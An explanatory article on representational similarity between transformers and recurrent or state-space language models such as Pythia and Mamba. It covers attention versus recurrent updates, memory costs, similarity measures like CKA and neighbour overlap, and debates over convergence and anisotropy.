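# Representational similarity between transformers and state-space or recurrent language models

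## How transformers and recurrent language models carry information

Language models predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. Most large ones are transformers, a 2017 design that keeps a record of every earlier piece and computes with the whole record at each step. Recurrent language models, the main alternative, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size block of numbers. Examples include RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and the state-space model Mamba. Hybrid models combine the two designs.

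Transformers and recurrent language models trained on similar text predict text about equally well at small and moderate sizes. Two networks could reach the same predictions through similar or quite different internal descriptions of the text, and researchers who study representational similarity try to find out which. The architectures differ mainly in how information from earlier in a text reaches the current word.

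### What the two families share

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In Pythia-160M (a small transformer) and Mamba-130m (a small state-space model), each vector is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at each position is a running sum of what the layers below have added, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

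Part of each layer processes each position separately. In a transformer, this part is a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Another part, the token mixer, moves information between positions. In "The keys were on the table, so Ana picked them up", the vector at "them" can contain information about the keys only if a token mixer has moved it there. Information only moves forward, because the model has to predict each token without access to the ones that follow.

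### Attention and the KV cache

The transformer's token mixer is attention. From the residual stream at each position, an attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. At position t it takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position up to t, which gives one score per position. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so that they become positive weights summing to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

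yₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ vₛ, with wₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ)

Both sums run from position 1 to position t. In practice, the layer also divides the scores by a constant before exponentiating. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens become weights of roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so a modest difference in score produces a large difference in weight. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer.

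A transformer uses each query only at its own position but reuses the keys and values at every later one, so it stores them in a KV cache as it generates text. The cache grows by the same amount with each token. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

### The recurrent update

A recurrent layer keeps a state h of fixed size. At each token it updates the state and then reads an output from it:

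hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input to the layer. Aₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ sets how the new input enters the state, and Cₜ sets what the layer reads out. The update is linear in the state, unlike in older recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

In earlier state-space models, A, B and C were the same at every step. Mamba's main change was to compute them from the current token, which its designers call selection. Most of the effect comes from the step size Δₜ. A large Δₜ drives Aₜ towards zero, which erases the state and replaces it with the current input, while a small Δₜ leaves the state almost unchanged, so the token has little effect. Gu and Dao tested selection on a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. A plain stack of layers scored 18.3% with fixed coefficients and 97.0% when the only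 change was to make them input-dependent.

Mamba applies the recurrence separately to each of many channels. Mamba-130m widens the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 1,536 channels, and each channel has a state of 16 numbers. Other models arrange the state as a matrix S, and the easiest way to see why is to start from attention and remove the softmax. The output is then

yₜ = Σₛ (qₜ·kₛ) vₛ = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ

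The sum in the last bracket does not involve the query, so a layer can keep it as a running total, adding vₜkₜᵀ at each token, without storing the individual keys and values. This method, called linear attention, is the same recurrence as before, with the key in the role of B, the value in the role of x and the query in the role of C. Softmax prevents this regrouping because it exponentiates each product of query and key before the sum. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, note that the exponential factors into a query part and a key part only if both have infinitely many dimensions.

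Linear attention can only add information to its state. Later designs also remove old information, in different ways, as the updates below show. The updates follow *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) and *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Layer | State update | What happens to older contents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Nothing; new pairs pile on top |
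| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Everything shrinks by one factor |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | The new value replaces part of what the current key retrieves |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | General shrinking plus replacement at the current key |
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(diag(wₜ) − κₜ(aₜ⊙κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ | Shrinking and replacement at separate rates for each key channel |

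DeltaNet multiplies the old state by the current key, Sₜ₋₁kₜ, to retrieve the value the state holds under that key. It then removes a fraction βₜ of that value and writes the same fraction of the new one. If the key has length 1, reading the state with it afterwards returns (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one, and anything stored under keys at right angles to it stays the same. Mamba-2, by contrast, can only forget one key-value pair by fading all of them. Gated DeltaNet adds Mamba-2's general fading to DeltaNet's update, so the layer can also clear the whole state quickly when the subject changes.

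In RWKV-7, the vector wₜ holds a separate decay rate for each channel, aₜ holds a separate replacement rate for each channel, and the removal key κₜ can differ from the key used for writing. Earlier versions of RWKV use different recurrences, so a finding about one version may not hold for another. Version 4 kept a vector as its state and decayed it at fixed rates, version 5 replaced the vector with a matrix, and version 6 made the decay depend on the input.

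### The attention matrix inside a recurrence

Recurrence and attention look like opposite ways to handle the past, but a few lines of algebra bring them close together. Start with an empty state and substitute each step into the next:

h₁ = B₁x₁
h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂
h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Multiplying each state by its C gives the outputs, and every output turns out to be a weighted sum of the inputs so far. For three tokens the weights are:

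| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | C₁B₁ | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | C₂A₂B₁ | C₂B₂ | 0 |
| y₃ | C₃A₃A₂B₁ | C₃A₃B₂ | C₃B₃ |

In general, the weight of token s in the output of a state-space layer at token t is CₜAₜ…Aₛ₊₁Bₛ. These weights form a matrix of the same shape as an attention matrix, whose entries are the softmax weights wₜₛ. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these matrices for Mamba and used them to apply interpretability methods built for transformers. A layer of Mamba-130m has 1,536 such matrices, one per channel, each of which is a sum of 16 matrices, whereas a layer of Pythia-160M has 12 attention matrices, one per head. The Mamba matrices are far from independent, because all the channels in a layer share the same B and C projections and differ only in their decay and step size.

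According to *Differential Mamba* (2025), Zimerman and colleagues later extended the unrolling from just the recurrence to most of the Mamba block, including its convolution and gate. They also extended it to RWKV and to Griffin, a hybrid model from Google DeepMind.

A recurrent layer mixes tokens through a matrix of attention weights. It has no softmax, so weights can be negative and a row need not sum to 1. But the matrix is constrained, because the weight between two tokens depends on every token between them. In Mamba-2, the weight is qₜ·kₛ multiplied by every decay factor from s + 1 to t, so a single token with a decay factor near zero cuts off later tokens from everything before it. In an attention layer, the tokens in between affect the weight only through the softmax normalization.

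The most fundamental restriction is on the matrix's rank, the number of independent patterns among its rows. Dao and Gu proved that in a state-space model with N numbers in its state, any block of the matrix that lies on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. If N = 1, everything tokens 5 and 6 receive from tokens 1 to 4 passes through a single number, the state after token 4. Tokens 5 and 6 each receive a multiple of that number, so tokens 1 to 4 contribute to both in the same proportions, and row 6 is a scaled copy of row 5 over those columns. An attention head doesn't have this limit. It can draw nearly all of token 5's input from token 2 and nearly all of token 6's from token 3.

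In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) show that, for any one text, a state-space recurrence can reproduce an attention head's matrix exactly if its state is at least as large as the highest rank among the matrix blocks that link past to future. That rank can be as high as the number of tokens, in which case the state compresses nothing. The recurrence also needs different coefficients for different texts, whereas a trained layer uses one set of weights for all of them. The result locates the difference between the two families in how many separate patterns of dependence they can carry from past to future. Experiments are needed to determine how much this limits recall in practice.

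### The short convolution

Most of these models contain a second, simpler token mixer. Before the recurrence, Mamba passes each channel through a short convolution, a small learned filter that replaces the channel's current value with a weighted sum of that value and the few before it. In Mamba-130m the filter spans four tokens. Gated DeltaNet applies a short convolution to its queries, keys and values. RWKV-7 uses a similar operation called token shift, which blends each position's vector with the previous position's in proportions learned separately for each channel.

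The convolution spans only four tokens, but it means that the key a Gated DeltaNet layer writes into its state can describe a token together with its predecessor. A standard attention layer computes each key from the residual stream at a single position, so it can use such a combination only if an earlier layer has already put it there. The convolution also makes the claim "Mamba carries this information forward" ambiguous, because the information may have travelled through the state, the convolution or both. An experiment has to separate these routes.

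### One memory count

Two small models of similar size, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m, make the difference in storage concrete. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and a width of 768, and in each layer it stores one key and one value of that width for every token:

12 × 768 × 2 = 18,432 numbers per token

A configuration file for Mamba-130m on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists 24 layers, 1,536 channels and a state size of 16. The whole recurrent state is

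24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers

however long the text. The second figure is exactly 32 times the first. The transformer's cache thus matches Mamba's state at 32 tokens, about the length of a longish sentence, and exceeds it from then on. At 2,048 tokens, the length of text on which both models trained, the cache holds about 37.7 million numbers, or 64 times as many as the state.

The count leaves out the convolution, which needs the last three inputs of every channel. Including them adds 110,592 numbers and raises the length at which the two memories are equal in size to 38 tokens. The compressed memory is larger for texts shorter than that, so a comparison that uses single sentences may barely test its capacity.

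### Hybrid models

Hybrid models use attention for some of the token mixing and recurrent layers for the rest. The most common arrangement interleaves the two kinds of layer. AI21's Jamba2 alternates Mamba layers with transformer layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 places attention layers at intervals among Gated DeltaNet layers. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, instead runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel inside each layer and combines their outputs. Attention can also be limited to a sliding window of recent tokens, which reduces computation and stops the cache from growing once the window is full. Yang and colleagues combined Gated DeltaNet with a window of 2,048 tokens.

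Only the attention layers in a hybrid model need a KV cache, so the cache shrinks in proportion to the share of attention layers replaced. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted existing Qwen3 transformers of 8 and 32 billion parameters into hybrids by replacing half of the attention layers, which cut the cache by about half. It is less clear what each kind of layer contributes to a hybrid's behaviour.

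As of 2026, several large developers have released whole families of hybrid models. Most large-scale models are still transformers, however, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues give this as a reason to convert transformers into hybrids instead of training hybrids from scratch.

Most of what researchers know about the insides of language models comes from studying transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ask whether these findings transfer to other models, because the answer affects how much of this knowledge will remain useful if architectures change. A property that comes from the task of predicting text should also appear in Mamba, but if it comes from attention, researchers may have to study that aspect of recurrent and hybrid models from scratch.

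### Why Pythia and Mamba, and why the residual stream

Cross-architecture studies often compare Pythia, a suite of transformers from the research group EleutherAI, with Mamba, a suite trained by Gu and Dao. Both suites use the same tokenizer, so they split a text into the same tokens and researchers can compare the two models' vectors for each token. Both learned from 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and their sizes roughly match, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Five of the smaller Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, also have reruns from different random seeds, nine per size according to Hugging Face's *pythia 160m seed1* page. These reruns show how much two models can differ even when they share an architecture.

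Mamba-130m has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12 because each Mamba block combines the roles of token mixer and MLP, and two blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. Most of the difference in total size comes from Pythia's use of separate embedding tables for input and output.

Differences between Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m, the smallest pair, could arise because Pythia-160M is a much worse model. Gu and Dao measured perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, where a score of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Mamba-130m scored 10.56 and Pythia-160M scored 29.64. The larger pairs are better for comparison because their scores are closer. At the next size up, Mamba scored 8.28 and Pythia 9.95, and at 1.4 billion parameters they scored 6.80 and 7.51.

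Peng and colleagues released RWKV-7 models trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer to allow further comparisons. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, each with 1.3 billion parameters, under identical conditions, which also removes differences in training recipe.

Nearly all of this research examines the residual stream. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) explicitly exclude the recurrent state to keep the comparison between architectures like for like. After any layer, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m each have 768 numbers at each token position, which serve as input to the next layer. The recurrent state has no directly comparable counterpart in the transformer. In Mamba-130m, it is an array of 1,536 by 16 numbers per layer that mixes information from all earlier tokens, while the transformer has a cache that stores a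 separate entry for each token and grows with the length of the text.

Comparing residual streams is sensible, but it captures only what the layers have already brought to each position. It leaves out the state or the cache, which holds what the layers could still bring to a later position. Two models might therefore agree closely at every token of a long contract even if, by the last page, only one can still recover the date in the second clause.

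## What it means for two models to represent text similarly

Researchers call two models "similar" in at least four senses, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the rest.

| Claim | What the two models share | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Their predictions | Compare the probabilities they give to the next token |
| Same geometry | Which tokens have vectors close together and which far apart | Linear CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap |
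| Same features | Individual directions that stand for the same property, such as being inside a quotation | Match directions one by one |
| Same mechanism | The steps that turn features into a prediction | Change an activation in each model and compare the effects |

Similarity in behaviour is the easiest kind to find. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) follows Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models through training on the same web text, with six random seeds per architecture, and finds that their behaviour goes through consistent phases. Three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models give to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. A model could track these quantities internally in many ways.

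Two models can behave identically and still represent text with different geometry. Suppose a network ends by multiplying its vector h by a matrix W. Replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, where V is any invertible matrix. The output is the same, because WV⁻¹Vh = Wh, but V can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the distances between tokens can change a great deal. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied this freedom in linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely in geometry at any finite amount of data they tried. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data, so agreement depended on the training method as well as the task.

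Models can also have geometrically similar representations but give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 transformers on 800 reasoning problems using linear CKA, which scores geometric similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs of models averaged 0.906 when they gave the same answer and 0.951 when they gave different ones.

Features are harder to compare because two of them can be active on nearly the same inputs and still represent different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the example of detectors for fur texture and for a dog's body. Their activations would correlate strongly across photographs, but only the dog detector should respond to a shaved dog.

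*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines the mechanisms that transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use to compare numbers. In models of the Qwen family, a few attention heads write the relevant signal into the residual stream. In other families, the signal appears much earlier and many components contribute to it, although the models behave similarly on the task. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports more overlap between image classifiers, where a few hundred features shared by a pair of models typically recover 89 to 98% of the accuracy of each model's full circuit. How much mechanisms overlap probably depends on the task and the models, and a single matching prediction is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism.

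### Linear CKA

To compare geometry, researchers run both models on the same n tokens and collect the residual stream vectors from one layer of each. These form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of tokens in the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results, so linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The models need not have the same width, because both tables are n by n.

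The linear CKA score doesn't change when all of a model's vectors are rotated, because their dot products stay the same, or when they are all multiplied by one number, because that number cancels out of the formula. Stretching a single direction does change the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, who brought the measure into this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), wanted this sensitivity. They argued that the size of a direction carries information, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions. Linear CKA could also identify the corresponding layers of such networks where earlier measures failed.

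### Whitening

The same sensitivity causes trouble when one direction is much larger than the others. Let a, b and c be lists of n numbers, one per token. Each list has mean zero and Euclidean norm 1, and no two are correlated. One model represents the tokens as X = [10a, b] and the other as Y = [10a, c]. The models share their first feature, but their second features are uncorrelated.

Both XᵀX and YᵀY have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀY has a single nonzero entry, 100, from the shared feature. Therefore

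CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The unrelated features hardly register. Whitening rescales each representation so that every direction has equal variance. Up to a common factor, the matrices become [a, b] and [a, c], and

CKA after whitening = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

which is a fair description of two models that share one feature out of two.

Raw CKA can also understate similarity. If X = [10a, b] and Y = [a, 10b], the models have the same two features at different scales, but their CKA score is 200 / 10,001, or about 0.02. Whitening raises the score to 1.

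Both errors could occur here, because a single direction accounts for much of the variance in Pythia's residual stream, while Mamba's variance is spread more evenly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whiten both models' representations before computing CKA. They estimate the covariance from 10,000 tokens of general text and use the same estimate for text on particular subjects, such as sentences about people's occupations. Whitening each subject separately would erase the pattern of variance they want to compare.

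Whitening makes the score invariant to every invertible linear map, so a small, noisy direction counts as much as a large one that the model relies on. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, any score with this invariance is the same for every full-rank representation, which makes it useless. A whitened comparison therefore needs far more tokens than dimensions.

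### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

Linear CKA sums over all pairs of tokens, near and far. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the closest ones. For each token i, take the k tokens nearest to it in the first model, N_X(i), and the k nearest in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share they have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models share six of the ten nearest neighbours of "bank" in a sentence about a river, that token contributes 0.6.

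Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on the order of distances from each token. A distortion that doubles small distances and triples large ones leaves every neighbour in place, though it can lower CKA. Among linear transformations, the overlap is invariant only to rotation and uniform rescaling, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it as invariant to global linear transformations in general. For example, if a token at (0, 0) has neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearer one is (1, 0). Tripling the first coordinate moves that neighbour to (3, 0), which makes (0, 2) the nearer one.

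| Change to one model's vectors | Linear CKA | Linear CKA after whitening | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same | Same |
| Uniform rescaling | Same | Same | Same |
| Any other invertible linear map | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Distortion that keeps the order of all distances | Can change | Can change | Same |

The overlap also depends on the number of tokens in the sample. With more tokens, each token's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, so the score tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues kept k at 10 and enlarged their set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds barely changed. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless k is a similar fraction of the sample size,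 and a drop as the sample grows can indicate that two models agree only coarsely.

### Fitted maps and probes

Another way to compare two models is to try to translate one into the other. Researchers fit a matrix B that predicts X from Y and report the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Unlike CKA, this measure depends on the direction of the mapping. If one model's vectors contain everything in the other's and more, the map works well from the first model to the second but badly in reverse. The measure also has the same problem with large directions. For X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c], predicting X from Y explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99%, but recovers nothing of b.

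Stitching passes the output of one model's lower layers through a learned linear layer into the upper layers of another model. If the combined model performs well, the upper layers could use what the lower layers produced. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched image classifiers and found early layers more interchangeable than late ones. If a Mamba and a Pythia were stitched together, the upper layers would have to build their own cache or state from the translated vectors, so stitching at every position would also test whether those vectors contain the information needed for later tokens. Success would still show only that a linear translation exists. The two models may use the information differently, or one may not use it at all.

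A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict one property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a model's vectors. If probes succeed equally on two models, both encode the property in a form that is easy to extract, but the direction a probe finds in one model need not correspond to anything in the other.

Usama and Chang tried a stricter version. They trained a probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the protocol. They concluded that the models share information they barely use. Another possible explanation is that a probe with so small an advantage missed most of what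 the models do use.

### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.8 means little without an untrained baseline. Usama and Chang found that pairs of randomly initialized transformers scored 0.864 on average, while trained pairs scored 0.612. Untrained models can look alike partly because they receive the same input. Within any model, two occurrences of "the" start as the same vector, so even random layers tend to place them near each other. A comparison between Pythia and Mamba therefore needs an untrained pair with the same two architectures, to separate similarity that comes from training from similarity that comes from the tokens and architectures.

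The seed baseline sets the upper end of the scale. If two Pythia models trained with different seeds score 0.75, then a Pythia and a Mamba that score 0.7 are about as similar as one could expect. But if the two Pythia models score 0.95, a score of 0.7 means that the Pythia and the Mamba differ by much more than a change of seed would produce. The reruns of the smaller Pythia models allow this comparison up to 410 million parameters.

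Chance is a third reference point, and it differs between measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected neighbour overlap of two unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), whatever their width. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. The chance level of linear CKA grows with width and shrinks with sample size. Shi and colleagues give its value when one shuffles the inputs of one model at random:

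expected CKA = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1)

D is the effective number of dimensions. It is close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance, and it equals the full width after whitening. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m both have a width of 768. For two whitened representations of that width, chance alone gives a similarity score of about 0.08 with 10,000 tokens and 0.77 with 1,000.

Gröger and colleagues estimate chance directly, for any measure. They shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. They take a high threshold τ from the results, usually the 95th percentile, and rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

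calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m have 12 × 24 = 288 pairs of layers, and the best score will be misleadingly high even if the models have nothing in common. To correct for this, researchers can also take the maximum over all pairs within each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer.

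The method assumes that inputs are interchangeable. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so researchers may have to shuffle tokens within documents or move whole documents together. The untrained baseline is still necessary because shuffling also breaks the match between identical tokens, so two models can beat this null merely by encoding word identity.

### Universality and the Platonic hypothesis

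Two broad hypotheses predict that transformers and recurrent models should be similar, though in different senses. Olah and colleagues proposed universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." By circuits they mean features and the weights connecting them, so the claim covers both features and mechanisms. Their evidence came from image classifiers, where detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that a rigorous test would require characterizing particular features, finding those same features (not just correlated ones) in many models, and then showing that similar weights connect them.

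The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns geometry. Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They measured neighbour overlap among 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones resembled each other more. They then compared language models given captions with vision models given the matching pictures, and found that better language models aligned more closely with the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, which is many times the chance level but far below 1, and they left open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference.

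Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger models get closer to the best available representation, even if their architectures differ. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. A Mamba and a Pythia of equal size, trained on the same text, should converge more easily than a language model and a vision model. But Huh and colleagues also suggest that two representations can align only as far as their shared information and each model's capacity allow. For example, if a recurrent state has lost a date from early in a contract, convergence elsewhere will not restore it.

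Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with calibrated scores, on 204 pairs of models and 1,024 inputs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasizes short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They propose replacing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

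The positive half of that result is better supported than the negative half. Shi and colleagues traced the lost CKA trend at least partly to calibrating the maximum over layers. The chance threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, and in some model families it grows with model size at least as fast as the raw score. In LLaMA-1, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

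Even the neighbour trend depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. In the BLOOMZ family, at middle depth, Shi and colleagues found size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. A few very large coordinates can therefore reverse the apparent trend in both measures. This is a particular concern when one model concentrates its variance far more than the other.

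## Overall geometry and local neighbourhoods

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz made the most direct comparison of how the two families arrange their vectors. They studied two transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B) and the 3-billion-parameter hybrid Jamba2. They ran each model on 1,500 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gathered about 500,000 residual stream vectors from every layer. The two families spread these vectors through space very differently, but they were much more similar in how they arranged sentences about a single kind of fact and in which tokens were neighbours.

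### Three measures of spread

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a layer's vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the share of the total variance along the first direction, called PC1.

They also used RankMe, which estimates how many directions the cloud occupies. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed it as a way to choose between image models without labelled data:

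RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Here σₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of vectors, roughly the length of the cloud in direction k. If the cloud is equally long in ten directions and has no length in the others, RankMe is 10.

IsoScore, the last of the three, runs from 0, when all the variance lies in one direction, to 1, when every direction has the same variance. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define it through the distance between a model's list of variances and a perfectly even list. Their formula simplifies to

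IsoScore = (D − 1) / (d − 1), with D = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

where λₖ is the variance in direction k and d is the width of the model. D is the same effective number of dimensions that sets the chance level of linear CKA.

These measures can disagree badly. Take a cloud with 101 directions and stretch one of them to ten times the length of the others:

| Cloud | PC1 share | RankMe | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
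| 101 equal directions | 1% | 101 | 1 |
| One direction ten times as long as the other 100 | 50% | 89 | 0.03 |

Variance is the square of length, so the long direction has a hundred times the variance of any other. The PC1 share and IsoScore depend on variance, so they change greatly. RankMe depends on length, and its value is still 89 directions. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of a single method, because other things besides rank affect performance, so a higher score for Mamba than for Pythia would not mean that Mamba's representations are better.

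### Concentration in transformers

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the state-space models had a higher RankMe than transformers of the same size at all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and much higher PC1 shares, whatever their size, and Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. The scores for Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B typically varied by about half a percent or less across five samples of text from FineWeb-Edu.

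Jamba2 allows attention and Mamba layers to be compared within one network. Each attention layer lowered RankMe and raised the PC1 share, and the Mamba layers after it gradually undid both changes. Differences in training data or recipe cannot explain this, since all the layers were trained together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take it as strong evidence that attention is the main cause of the concentration. It is good evidence, but a transformer layer contains an MLP as well as attention, and measurements taken after whole layers can't separate their effects.

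The paper's description of this result almost certainly contains a slip. It states that attention layers increase both IsoScore and the PC1 share, making the representations more like a transformer's. Attention layers presumably lower IsoScore instead, since the transformers in the same study have low IsoScores. The two measures also tend to move in opposite directions by construction. If PC1 takes a larger share and the other directions keep their proportions, D has to fall. When PC1 holds half the variance, D cannot exceed 4, so IsoScore is at most 0.0015 in a model 2,048 numbers wide. The figure caption mentions only the rise in PC1, and the introduction describes a sharp shift towards anisotropy.

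### The dispute over attention

The vectors in a transformer tend to point in similar directions. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found a high average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors even in models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabulary. They were testing a common explanation based on word frequency, in which training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction and so shifts the whole set of vectors away from the origin. Similarity was also high in most transformers for speech and images, with a few exceptions among the image models, but close to zero in most convolutional image networks.

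Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the transformer and found that even an untrained block made its outputs slightly more similar to each other than its inputs. As a BERT model trained, the average query and average key in a head drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while the attention weights became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it, because longer and better aligned vectors have larger dot products. The softmax cancels any part of the score that is equal for all keys, so the drift can sharpen attention only by magnifying the differences between keys along that line.

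Machina and Mercer (2024) disagree in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They report, as a counterexample, that the large Pythia models are isotropic and optimize their final layer norm, the rescaling step just before the output, for isotropy. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz accept that Pythia is less anisotropic than other transformers but find it much more anisotropic than Mamba.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. A round cloud far from the origin has an IsoScore of 1 but a high average cosine similarity, because all its points lie in roughly the same direction. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin scores near 0 on both. Rudman and colleagues argue that average cosine similarity doesn't measure isotropy, since subtracting the mean makes any cloud look isotropic by that measure. In GPT-2, the entries of the mean vector range from about −32 to 198. Godey and colleagues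 mostly measured how far the cloud sits from the origin, while the PC1 share describes its shape, so their result supports the explanation of Jamba2 less directly than it seems to.

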